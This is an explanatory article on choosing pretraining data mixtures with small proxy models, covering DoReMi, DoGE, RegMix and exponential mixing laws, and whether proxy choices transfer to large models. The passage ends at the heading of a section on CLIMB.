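# Choosing pretraining data with small proxy models, and whether the choice transfers to large models

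## Why small models are used to choose training data

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text in units called tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Developers train it in stages, and the first and most expensive is pretraining. The network processes a very large body of text in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gives a higher probability to the text that came next. Before pretraining, the developer has to decide which text to use and how much of each kind.

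A domain is a group of training documents that the developer treats as one unit, such as web pages, code, scientific papers or encyclopaedia articles. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their domains are either whole sources or topics within a source. A mixture is a list of non-negative shares, one for each domain, that add up to one. A training run of R tokens draws p × R tokens from a domain with share p.

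Because the domains' shares add up to a fixed total, raising one lowers the others, so nobody can measure the effect of a domain in isolation. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) re-analysed a public set of small training runs with this in mind. Scientific papers, court opinions and code looked like poor choices when the analysis credited each domain separately, but were useful in combination with web text.

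Filtering is also a decision about weights, made document by document. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes a selection method as giving every document a whole number, which is the number of times it appears in the final dataset. A filter can give only one or zero, which removes the document, while mixing can give any whole number and usually gives the same one to all documents in a domain. The complete set of choices (domains, mixture, filters and removal of duplicates) is a data recipe.

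### Loss and other scores

The usual measure of a pretrained model is its loss on text held back from training. The loss is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3.11 is a perplexity of about 22, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 22 equally likely tokens.

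Both numbers depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Bits-per-byte (BPB) removes most of that dependence by converting the total loss on a text to bits and dividing by the text's length in bytes. If a token covers four bytes on average, a loss of 3.11 comes to 4.49 bits per token, or 1.12 BPB. Lower is better for all three measures. *Olmix* (Chen et al.) computes BPB on the correct answers to 52 test tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. This shows how much probability the model assigns to a correct answer, even when the model is too small to pick it.

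A model's loss is a proxy metric, an easily measured score used in place of the result that is wanted. So is the score that a quality classifier gives to a web page. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that people optimise hard tends to stop tracking the goal it stood for. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winner's lead over the field is then error, and the amount of error grows as the search takes in more candidates. Averaging repeated measurements reduces this error, but it doesn't correct systematic differences between the score and the goal. For example, a filter that keeps the few per cent of web pages most like an encyclopaedia selects for that resemblance, whether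 or not a model learns anything from the pages.

### The cost of searching at full size

The direct way to choose a mixture is to train the full-size model on every candidate and keep the best. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe this as a two-level problem. The inner level trains a model on a given mixture, and the outer level searches for the mixture whose trained model has the lowest loss. Each step of the outer search therefore requires a full training run, and there are many mixtures to try. Seven domains with shares in steps of ten percentage points give 8,008 possible mixtures, and 24 domains with steps of five points give about 960 billion.

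A standard approximation, which Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, also use, puts the arithmetic operations in a training run at 6 × parameters × tokens. (Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out the adjustment.) The small models behind Olmo 3 had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. Set one of them beside a model with 7 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens:

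- small run: 6 × 30 million × 3 billion = 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations
- large run: 6 × 7 billion × 5 trillion = 2.1 × 10²³ operations

The large run takes as much compute as 390,000 small ones. The figure of five trillion tokens is illustrative but not excessive, since *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of up to 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. For 24 domains, the rule of thumb in *Olmix* calls for at least 75 small runs. Together, 75 small runs would add about 0.02% to the compute needed for the large run, whereas doing them at full size would take 75 times the compute of that run.

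A proxy model is a small model that a developer trains only to learn which data is better for training a large one, the target model. Some methods, such as DoReMi, adjust each data source's share of the mixture during a single proxy run. Others train many proxies on different mixtures and fit a surrogate, a formula that predicts performance from the mixture.

The two runs above differ in both size and the number of training tokens per parameter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses 20 tokens per parameter, known as the "Chinchilla" ratio after a 2022 study that found it to be about the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Developers often go well beyond this ratio because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. In the example, the 30-million-parameter proxy gets 100 tokens per parameter and the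 7-billion-parameter target gets about 700. The target is 233 times larger and gets about seven times as many tokens per parameter, so a data choice made with the proxy has to hold across both differences.

### The argument in five premises

Low cost does not make a proxy informative. To get from "this mixture won among small models" to "train the large model on it", a developer needs five things to be true:

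1. The search finds a good mixture at the proxy's own scale.
2. The ordering of mixtures holds as the model and the token budget grow.
3. The ordering holds under the training settings that the target model will use.
4. The metric tracks what the model is for.
5. The advantage survives the selection stages that come later.

The search can pick a poor mixture even for the small models. A swarm of proxy runs covers a tiny part of the possible mixtures, training runs vary by chance, and the surrogate may have the wrong functional form. This is easy to check, since a test run uses no more compute than a search run.

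Method papers tend to state the premise about growth openly. Liu and colleagues call it the "rank invariance of data mixtures" and assume it for both model size and number of tokens. A pilot study for *Domain2Vec* (2025) directly supports it. Six mixtures of two text collections kept nearly the same ranking between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. That is an easy case, though, and the survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) lists growth in model size and growth in data as two separate reasons why a proxy's best mixture may not transfer.

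Training settings matter because, as Wang and colleagues describe it, companies split the work between two teams. A data team compares recipes on small models, all with identical settings, and passes the best one to a training team, which then tunes the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and other settings for that dataset. The best recipe is therefore the one that produces the best model after tuning, which may not be the one that did best under the fixed settings. Testing this takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues' study took more than 20,000 training runs, even though no target model had more than 1 billion parameters.

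*Domain2Vec* also reports, in tension with its first finding, that the ranking of mixtures differed greatly from one validation text to another. The best mixture therefore depends on what the developer wants it to be best for. Developers can't simply measure performance for that purpose on the proxy. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), small models' accuracy on benchmarks is noisy or no better than guessing, and their loss on generic text correlates poorly with later performance on tasks.

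The last premise arises because data selection happens in sequence. Albalak and colleagues give the example of a filter that removes documents, a cleaning step that removes passages from the remaining ones, and a mixing step that sets how often to use what is left. No later step can restore a document that the filter removed. The sequence also continues after pretraining. In their survey of mixing methods, Chen and colleagues argue that a mixture heavy in narrow or biased sources may make later safety training harder, an effect that would not appear in the pretraining loss.

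### Four meanings of transfer

A choice transfers if it remains good for the target model, and "good" can mean four things here.

In the most literal sense, the choice transfers if, of all possible mixtures, the one with the lowest loss for the proxy also has the lowest loss for the target. A developer might instead want a list of candidates to keep the same order. Rank correlation measures this on a scale where 1 is identical order. Decision accuracy also measures it, and Magnusson and colleagues define it as the share of recipe pairs in which the recipe that does better in the small experiment also does better at target scale. They compared 25 recipes, and results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better recipe for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

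A developer who will train only one large model may only need to know which candidate recipe is best, and high decision accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Twenty-five recipes make 300 pairs. If a proxy's ranking swaps the top two recipes and is otherwise correct, its decision accuracy is 99.7%, but the developer who follows it will choose the wrong recipe. Another proxy's ranking could have 60 pairs in the wrong order, for an accuracy of 80%, and still lead to the right choice if none of those pairs includes the best recipe.

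The weakest requirement, and the one that matters for most purposes, is small regret, meaning that the chosen data does almost as well at target scale as the best available data. Wang and colleagues use a version for teams that can do a few large training runs. The team trains the target model on each of the proxy's top k recipes and keeps the best one. Regret is the gap in performance between that recipe and the best recipe overall.

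In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) show why the distinction matters. They mixed web text with WikiText, a small collection of good Wikipedia articles, in different proportions, trained models of several sizes on 3.74 billion tokens, and measured the loss on held-out WikiText. The best share of web text rose with model size. The table shows how much higher the 1.17-billion-parameter model's loss would have been with each share than with its best one.

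| Share of web text | Loss at 1.17B parameters | Regret | Best share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.4138 | 0.3040 | 124M model |
| 70% | 3.1777 | 0.0679 | |
| 75% | 3.2998 | 0.1900 | |
| 80% | 3.1145 | 0.0047 | 345M model |
| 85% | 3.1098 | 0 | 1.17B model |
| 90% | 3.1908 | 0.0810 | |

The optimum moved from 80% to 85% between 345 million and 1.17 billion parameters, so the choice did not transfer exactly. The regret, meaning the extra loss from using the 345-million-parameter model's optimum in the larger model, is 0.0047. This is not statistically significant and is smaller than the differences of up to 0.0085 that Zhou and colleagues saw when they repeated similar runs with new random seeds. Using the 124-million-parameter model's optimum would have raised the loss by 0.30, giving a perplexity of about 30 instead of 22.

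Distance from the best mixture also doesn't reliably predict regret. The 75% mixture is closer to the optimum than the 70% mixture, but its regret is almost three times as large. A report that the best mixture shifts with scale therefore doesn't show how much regret the proxy's choice would cause. Measuring that requires training the large model on the proxy's choice and comparing the result with those from other mixtures.

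In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) compared two formulas for choosing the data mixture for models of text and images. They fitted both formulas to small runs. In the first, the effect of the mixture is separate from the effects of model size and token count, so the recommended mixture is the same at every scale. In the second, these effects interact, so the recommended mixture changes with scale and includes, for instance, more plain text for larger models. They then trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on both recommended mixtures. The two mixtures performed about equally well, and both did better than equal shares, mixtures from earlier work and a range of random mixtures.

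## DoReMi: setting the mixture from one small training run

DoReMi (Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization) made choosing data with a proxy model prominent. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues used two models of 280 million parameters to set the mixture for a model of 8 billion. As far as they knew, nobody had shown before that a small language model's losses could be used to improve the training data of a much larger one. The method uses only losses on the training domains, so the developer doesn't need to specify the tasks the model is for.

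### The three steps

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a starting mixture, such as the dataset's default.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size while an algorithm keeps changing how much each domain counts. Record these domain weights at every step and average them over the run.
3. Use the averaged weights as the mixture for the target model, and train it in the ordinary way.

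The second step relies on Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), a technique for training models that do acceptably on every group in the data, and not just well on average. Xie and colleagues keep the weights and discard the robust model. The objective is

min over θ, max over α, of Σᵢ αᵢ × [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref)]

Here θ is the proxy's parameters and α is the domain weights. Lᵢ(θ) is the proxy's average loss per token on domain i, and Lᵢ(ref) is the reference model's. The difference in brackets is the excess loss. For any given proxy, the maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss, so the proxy is trained to minimize its largest excess loss.

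Subtracting the reference loss matters because a high loss can mean just that a text is unpredictable. A large excess loss means that the proxy hasn't yet learned text that a model of its size can learn. In a test with 280-million-parameter models, Xie and colleagues dropped the subtraction and weighted domains by the proxy's loss alone. A model trained on the resulting mixture had an average loss of 2.62, compared with 2.32 for the default mixture and 2.13 for DoReMi's. *ProMix* (2026), which applies the same design to robot training data, reports that without a reference model the weight goes to the domains with the highest loss, which are typically the noisiest.

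The algorithm approaches the maximum gradually. At each training step it does the following:

- It draws a batch in which every domain is equally likely.
- For each token it subtracts the reference loss from the proxy loss and replaces any negative result with zero. The average over a domain's tokens is the clipped excess loss, λᵢ.
- It multiplies each weight by exp(ηλᵢ), where the step size η is 1, and rescales the weights to add up to one.
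- It smooths the result by mixing in a small amount of equal weighting. With k domains, the new weight is (1 − c) × the rescaled weight + c/k, where c is 0.001. No weight can therefore reach zero.
- It adjusts the proxy's parameters, with each domain's loss multiplied by its new weight.

DoReMi clips negative excess losses to zero because Group DRO needs nonnegative losses. Since the clipping applies to each token separately, it can raise the average excess loss. If the proxy's loss is 0.4 higher than the reference's on one token and 0.4 lower on the next, the average excess is zero before clipping and 0.2 after.

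Here is one update for three domains that start with equal weights. The losses are invented, and the proxy's loss is never lower than the reference's on any token, so clipping changes nothing.

| Domain | Proxy loss | Reference loss | Excess λ | exp(λ) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.822 | 0.426 |
| Code | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.258 |
| Chat logs | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.350 | 0.316 |

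For web pages, 1/3 × 1.822 is 0.6074. Dividing by the sum of the three products, 1.4257, gives 0.4260, and smoothing changes this to 0.999 × 0.4260 + 0.001/3 = 0.4259. Web pages gain the most weight even though chat logs have the highest loss. Ten more steps with the same excess losses would put over 90% of the weight on web pages. In a real run, the extra weight makes the proxy improve faster on web pages, which shrinks their excess loss and lets the other domains' weights catch up.

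DoReMi averages the domain weights over the whole training run, so the result depends on the run's length. Xie and colleagues saw the weights change quickly in the first 50,000 of 200,000 steps and then settle. A shorter run would give a larger share to a domain whose weight is high only at the start.

### From 280 million to 8 billion parameters

The main experiment used the Pile, a public collection of text in 22 domains whose default mixture its creators had set by judgement. All the models trained for 200,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens, so the experiment tested whether the weights transferred to a larger model but not to a longer run. Training the small models for that long is also why the search took 8% of the target run's compute, whereas dozens of much shorter proxy runs can take a small fraction of one per cent. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian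 Domain Reweighting* (2026) criticises this heavy use of compute, arguing that optimising weights directly may require going through much of the corpus before the weights stabilise.

The 8-billion-parameter model was tested on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. Its average accuracy was 20.0% when trained on the default mixture and 26.6% when trained on DoReMi's. With DoReMi's mixture, it reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, about 2.6 times faster. The table shows some of DoReMi's mixture weights for this model, along with those from a 1-billion-parameter proxy.

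| Domain | Default | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| PubMed Abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
| StackExchange | 9.3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% |

The 8-billion-parameter model's loss also fell on all 22 domains, including ArXiv, whose share had been cut to almost nothing. Xie and colleagues show how this can happen with a toy example that has three domains and three tokens. The first domain always produces the same token, the second produces the three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces them with equal probability. Before training, the model gives every token equal probability. That is already correct for the third domain,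 so it needs no data, and the first takes very few samples to learn. DoReMi gave the domains weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0, and the model did better on all three than it did with equal shares. Training on one real domain can also improve the model on another, which the toy example leaves out.

The reported losses are oddly similar across domains. With the default mixture, all 22 lie between 1.58 and 1.71, although the domains range from source code to parliamentary debates. Other models show far larger differences. For example, DoGE's developers measured perplexities on seven domains that ranged from about 4 for code to 49 for web pages, or losses of 1.4 to 3.9. The task accuracies are probably more reliable evidence than the losses, but none of the five tasks tests code, mathematics or science, the kinds of text that DoReMi cut most.

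### A larger proxy chose a worse mixture

If small models are useful stand-ins for large ones, a proxy closer in size to the target should produce a data mixture at least as good as a smaller proxy's. Xie and colleagues tried four proxy sizes and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture.

| Source of the mixture | Average loss at 8B | Average accuracy at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.64 | 20.0% |
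| 70M proxy | 1.53 | 21.1% |
| 150M proxy | 1.52 | 22.5% |
| 280M proxy | 1.40 | 26.6% |
| 1B proxy | 1.54 | 22.4% |

All four mixtures beat the default, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that the method is robust to proxy size. But the 6.5-point gain is the largest of the four, and the other three were between 1 and 2.5 points. The advice to use a 280-million-parameter proxy is based on these same large runs, which a developer who needs a proxy would not have.

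Xie and colleagues suspect that Group DRO works less well on larger models. The proxy trains on equal amounts of each domain with rescaled losses, whereas the target model trains on different amounts of each domain, and the two procedures may diverge as models grow. The proxies' losses are consistent with this explanation. At 280 million parameters, the proxy had a slightly lower loss than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the default mixture (2.27 against 2.32). The larger proxies had higher losses than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.10 at 510 million parameters, 0.13 at 760 million and 0.15 at 1 billion. Xie and colleagues did not test the obvious remedy, a version of Group DRO that changes the sampling instead of the losses.

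On this explanation, the 1B proxy's weights were poor because the search went wrong at the proxy's own scale (the first of the five premises), rather than because a good choice failed to transfer. Even for a target of 1 billion parameters, those weights lowered the average loss only from 1.87 to 1.83. Xie and colleagues also mention that there may be several locally good mixtures, and that a run may end up at any one of them. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because changing the proxy's size changed both the quality of the search and the difference in size between the proxy and the target.

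### Running DoReMi repeatedly

The result also depends on the mixture used to train the reference model. Iterated DoReMi therefore uses the weights from each round as the starting mixture for the next, until no weight changes by more than 0.001. Xie and colleagues ran it on the dataset behind GLaM, an earlier Google model, starting with equal shares. The share of conversations rose from 10% to 22% between the first and second rounds, while that of forums fell from 16% to 4%, and the third round changed almost nothing.

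GLaM's developers used results on downstream tasks to choose their mixture, which included 27% conversations and 2% forums. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the second-round weights did about as well as one trained on that mixture, even though the developers had used some of the evaluation tasks to choose it. The first-round weights did no better than equal shares.

At 280 million parameters, however, the order was reversed, and models trained on the second-round weights were slightly less accurate than models trained on the first-round weights. A developer who compared the mixtures only at this size would have kept the one that did worse at the larger size. Chen and colleagues find that methods like DoReMi implicitly assume mixtures keep the same order across model sizes, but this assumption failed in DoReMi's own experiments.

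### DoGE: rewarding domains that help the others

DoReMi minimises the worst excess loss, but a developer usually wants a low average loss. *DoGE* (Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023) criticises this mismatch and DoReMi's dependence on a reference model, which the proxy can at best learn to imitate. Its method needs no reference model and optimises the average loss directly.

It works with gradients. The gradient of a domain's loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Write gⱼ for the gradient on domain j. A small training step on domain j lowers the loss on domain i roughly in proportion to the inner product gᵢ · gⱼ, which is large when the two gradients point the same way and negative when they conflict. Adding up over all k domains gives domain j's score:

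Wⱼ = gⱼ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

The score includes gⱼ · gⱼ, which is large while the proxy still has much to learn about domain j. The rest of the score measures how much training on domain j helps the other domains. The update has the same form as DoReMi's. It multiplies each weight by exp(ηWⱼ/μ) and then rescales the weights, where η is the learning rate and μ limits how far the weights can move in one step. The final mixture is again the average of the weights over the run.

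A developer with a particular target can replace the sum with the gradient on the target text. When Fan and colleagues made GitHub the target and removed it from the training data, DoGE gave 69% of the mixture to StackExchange, a set of question-and-answer sites with a lot of code. DoReMi has no way to specify a target. In a *DUET* (2025) experiment that aimed for accuracy on a truthfulness test, DoReMi spread the weight fairly evenly over the domains and did worse than a method that used feedback from the test.

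Fan and colleagues also found DoReMi unstable. On SlimPajama, a collection with seven domains, its weights oscillated strongly during training. Runs of 10,000 and 50,000 steps produced mixtures that differed by an average of 8 percentage points per domain, and only the mixture from the longer run did better than giving every domain an equal share. Changing the proxy from 60 million to 82 million parameters raised DoReMi's share for CommonCrawl, a web collection, from 27% to 38%. The same change raised DoGE's share for CommonCrawl from 20% to 21%. With the 82-million-parameter proxy, DoGE's run took 6 hours and DoReMi's took 39.

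Stable weights aren't necessarily good, and proxies of 60 to 124 million parameters cover a narrow range. The largest target model had 684 million parameters. Like DoReMi's larger proxies, DoGE's proxy did worse than an ordinary model of its size trained on equal shares.

### DoReMi as a baseline

Later comparisons mostly find smaller gains than the DoReMi paper did, and some find losses. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, reimplemented DoReMi on Dolma, the open dataset behind the first OLMo models. They used three starting mixtures (equal shares, shares proportional to domain size, and OLMo's own mixture) and trained target models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. They did this once with ample data and once with each domain cut down so that documents repeated.

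In all six cases, DoReMi's mixture ranked below the one it started from. With ample data and proportional starting shares, for example, the average rank among 15 methods worsened from 10.4 to 13.7. The tasks included code, mathematics and translation. DoReMi's mixture did worst when it started from equal shares with scarce data, ranking last on every task. Part of the reason may be that DoReMi doesn't cap repetition. *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (2024) warns that a large model can quickly overfit domains with high fixed weights.

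In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that DoReMi gave a small benefit on SlimPajama. They couldn't reproduce the original code at their scale, so they wrote their own version, with a proxy of 0.5 billion parameters and a target of 1.5 billion. Compared with the collection's natural proportions, DoReMi lowered the overall loss from 4.217 to 4.134 in a run of 6 billion tokens, and from 3.584 to 3.562 in a run of 30 billion. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose by about half a point, but every model scored between 25% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Unlike the original experiment on the Pile, the shorter run had clear trade-offs between domains, with the loss falling on web pages but rising from 2.64 to 3.42 on GitHub.

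DoReMi's improvement over the default mixture has held up on the Pile itself. In *REGMIX-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens and averaged accuracy over 13 tasks. The default mixture scored 44.8% and DoReMi's scored 47.1%. The Pile's default mixture gives a lot of weight to scientific papers and other specialised text, so a method that shifts weight to web pages has more room to improve on it than on the starting mixtures used with Dolma, which were already mostly web text or did well without further tuning.

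Methods that train many proxies now tend to do better than DoReMi. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tried 25 mixtures on 280-million-parameter proxies and used the results to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model. That model reached a lower loss than models trained on DoReMi's or DoGE's weights. The margin was narrow in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, where RegMix, which fits a regression to 512 proxies of 1 million parameters each, scored 47.4%. Their own extension, which changes the mixture during training, scored 48.4%.

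## Fitting a prediction formula to many small training runs

Many of the methods that train a large number of proxies share one scheme. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues divide this scheme into three steps:

1. Train a swarm, which is a set of proxy models that differ only in their mixture, and score each one.
2. Fit a surrogate to the mixtures and scores, so that it predicts the score of any other mixture.
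3. Find the mixture with the best predicted score and train the target model on it.

The fitted formula makes the search practical because it can score a million mixtures in seconds. The proxy models don't depend on one another, so a developer can train them all at once, and can later refit the formula to a different score without retraining them.

The surrogate is also a new source of error, because it assumes a formula for how loss depends on the shares. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Aioli* that existing mixing methods all amount to minimising average loss under a formula of this kind. They attribute the methods' inconsistent results to inaccurate parameter values in these formulas.

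### RegMix

For RegMix, Liu and colleagues drew 512 mixtures of 17 Pile domains from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of shares that add up to one. They based the distribution on the domains' actual sizes and controlled its spread with a scaling factor between 0.1 and 5. Low values give mixtures in which one or two domains make up nearly all of the data, and higher values give mixtures closer to the natural proportions. The team trained a proxy model with a nominal 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each mixture.

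To decide which score to predict, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on different mixtures and compared their losses on each domain with their benchmark accuracy. For most tasks, the loss on Pile-CC (general web text) tracked accuracy best, though they had expected the loss on Wikipedia to do so. They therefore fitted the surrogate to predict the Pile-CC loss. A developer who can't train 64 such models has to rely on this choice without checking it.

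The surrogate was LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Unlike a weighted sum of domain shares, it can represent how a domain's value depends on the other domains in the mixture. Liu and colleagues used it to score many random mixtures and averaged the best 100, which makes the result less dependent on the error in any one prediction.

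The predicted and actual rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98 for 256 new mixtures at the proxies' own size, and 0.97 for 64 mixtures at 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens. Linear regression reached 0.90 and 0.88. The number of proxies mattered more than the length of their training. With the same total compute, 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 proxies trained on 0.8 billion each.

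The 1-billion-parameter model trained on RegMix's mixture had a lower Pile-CC loss than any of the 64 models trained on other mixtures. Across the 13 tasks Liu and colleagues tested, it averaged 49.0%, compared with 47.9% for the best of the 64 and 43.7% for the worst. Finding the mixture took about 2% of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model, and a tenth of the compute used by DoReMi's search.

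The next table compares it with other ways of choosing a mixture. The second column of scores gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Mixture | Accuracy, 14 tasks | Accuracy, 9 tasks, no examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile's default | 45.1% | 39.5 ± 0.3% |
| DoReMi | 46.8% | 41.1 ± 0.3% |
| Pile-CC only | 46.8% | 41.2 ± 0.3% |
| RegMix | 47.3% | 41.5 ± 0.2% |

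RegMix found a very good mixture, but 87% of it was web text from Pile-CC. Training on Pile-CC alone gave most of the same benefit, scoring within half a point on these tasks. Predicting the loss on web text and then recommending web text is also not a hard test of a surrogate. In a harder test, Liu and colleagues removed Pile-CC from the training data and searched for the mixture of the other 16 domains that gave the lowest Pile-CC loss. RegMix still did better than the baselines.

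RegMix also trained two models of 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on its chosen mixture averaged 56.5% over 13 tasks, and the one trained on the Pile's default mixture averaged 54.5%. The largest gain was 8.3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, while scores on four tasks were slightly lower. No model of this size was trained only on web text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the search for a mixture contributed to the gain.

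The label "1 million parameters" for RegMix's proxies leaves out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. With 50,432 tokens and 256 numbers for each, the table adds 12.9 million parameters. Chen and colleagues inspected RegMix's code and estimated that the proxies have closer to 15 million parameters. The difference matters because, in their tests, proxies of 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, while proxies of 1 million were less reliable.

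Random sampling may also waste runs. Mao and Du used statistical methods for designing recipe experiments to choose proxy mixtures that make a surrogate's predictions as precise as possible on average. The resulting mixtures were mostly single domains, which show each domain's own effect, and half-and-half pairs, which show how two domains interact. In simulations, a surrogate fitted to about 350 such runs ranked mixtures as well as one fitted to RegMix's 512. However, the simulated losses came from a formula with exactly the pairwise interactions that the design is meant to detect, so it could save fewer runs in practice.

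### The exponential mixing law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a formula simple enough to fit with far fewer mixtures. They began with two domains, GitHub code and Pile-CC, and trained small models on five mixtures ranging from 25% to 75% code. When they subtracted a constant from the loss on either domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell linearly as that domain's share rose. They rejected a power law, the usual form in scaling research, because it goes to infinity as the share approaches zero, whereas a model that has seen no code still has a moderate loss on code.

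For more than two domains, they tried four ways of combining the exponentials. They fitted each to 24 mixtures of code, web text and books, and used it to predict the losses for eight others. Two of the four were accurate, and they kept the one with fewer coefficients:

lossᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢ × exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ)

Here pⱼ is the share of domain j, and i is the text on which the loss is measured. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove. When bᵢ is positive, training on domain j lowers the loss on text i if Aᵢⱼ is negative and raises it if Aᵢⱼ is positive. The formula is log-linear because, after subtracting cᵢ from the loss, the logarithm of the remainder is a linear function of the shares. The formula's average error on the eight test mixtures was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web text.

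Ye and colleagues sorted the Pile into five broad groups and fitted the coefficients. They found that most groups had little effect on one another, but some helped, as dialogue did for internet text, and others hurt, as code and mathematics did for prose.

Minimising a single formula of this kind always selects one domain, because the exponent is a weighted sum of the shares and is lowest when the whole mixture comes from the domain with the lowest coefficient. A developer gets a blend only by adding up several formulas that are lowest for different domains, such as one for code and one for question answering. For validation text of unknown composition, Ye and colleagues assume 30 hidden components and fit a formula to each. Each formula is convex (it curves upwards everywhere), so their sum is too, and a standard solver can find its lowest point exactly.

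Unlike RegMix, this method doesn't rely on rank invariance, because Ye and colleagues extrapolate the losses before they fit the mixing law:

- They train models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on each of 20 mixtures, for 30 billion tokens.
- For each model, they fit a curve of loss against training steps and extend it to the length of the target run.
- For each mixture, they fit a curve of loss against model size and extend it to the size of the target.
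- They fit the mixing law to the 20 extrapolated losses and choose the best mixture.

They applied this to RedPajama, an open collection with seven domains, to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on the chosen mixture reached the default mixture's final loss on the Pile's validation text after 73% of the steps. Its own final loss matched their estimate of what the default mixture would reach with 48% more training. It also had a lower loss than models trained on DoReMi's and DoGE's mixtures.

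However, training the four proxy sizes on 20 mixtures takes 3.4 × 10²¹ operations by the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, nearly six times as many as the target run. The same proxies would take less than 2% of the compute needed to train a much larger target, with 7 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, but the curves would have to extend much further.

Other formulas, including those proposed in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) and by Shukor and colleagues, include model size directly. The best formula for a single model size is also unsettled. In all four settings of *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), choosing the mixture with an extended linear regression gave lower test perplexity than choosing it with the exponential law or RegMix.

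### A worked example with two domains

Suppose that a developer has web text and code, and wants a low average BPB on question answering and code tasks. The web share is p and the code share is 1 − p. The swarm has given these two formulas (the numbers are invented):

- question-answering BPB = 0.8 + exp(−2p)
- code BPB = 0.5 + exp(−(1 − p))

More web text always helps question answering and hurts code. The average is lowest where the two effects balance, when 2 × exp(−2p) = exp(−(1 − p)). Taking logarithms gives 3p = 1 + ln 2, so p ≈ 0.564.

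| Web share | Question answering | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.800 | 0.868 | 1.334 |
| 50% | 1.168 | 1.107 | 1.137 |
| 56.4% | 1.124 | 1.147 | 1.135 |
| 80% | 1.002 | 1.319 | 1.160 |
| 100% | 0.935 | 1.500 | 1.218 |

An even split has a loss only 0.002 above the optimum, and any web share from 43% to 71% is within 0.01 of it. Near the bottom of a smooth curve, the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so a surrogate can miss the best share by a few percentage points with little extra loss. The flatness also makes the exact optimum hard to locate, because small random differences between training runs can hide the differences between good mixtures. If a developer repeats the search and gets a noticeably different mixture, that doesn't mean either search failed.

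The average obscures a trade-off. Raising the share of web text from 50% to 56.4% improves question answering by 0.044 but worsens code by 0.040. A developer who cares more about one of these tasks should change the weights in the average.

### CLIMB: concentrating the runs on good mixtures

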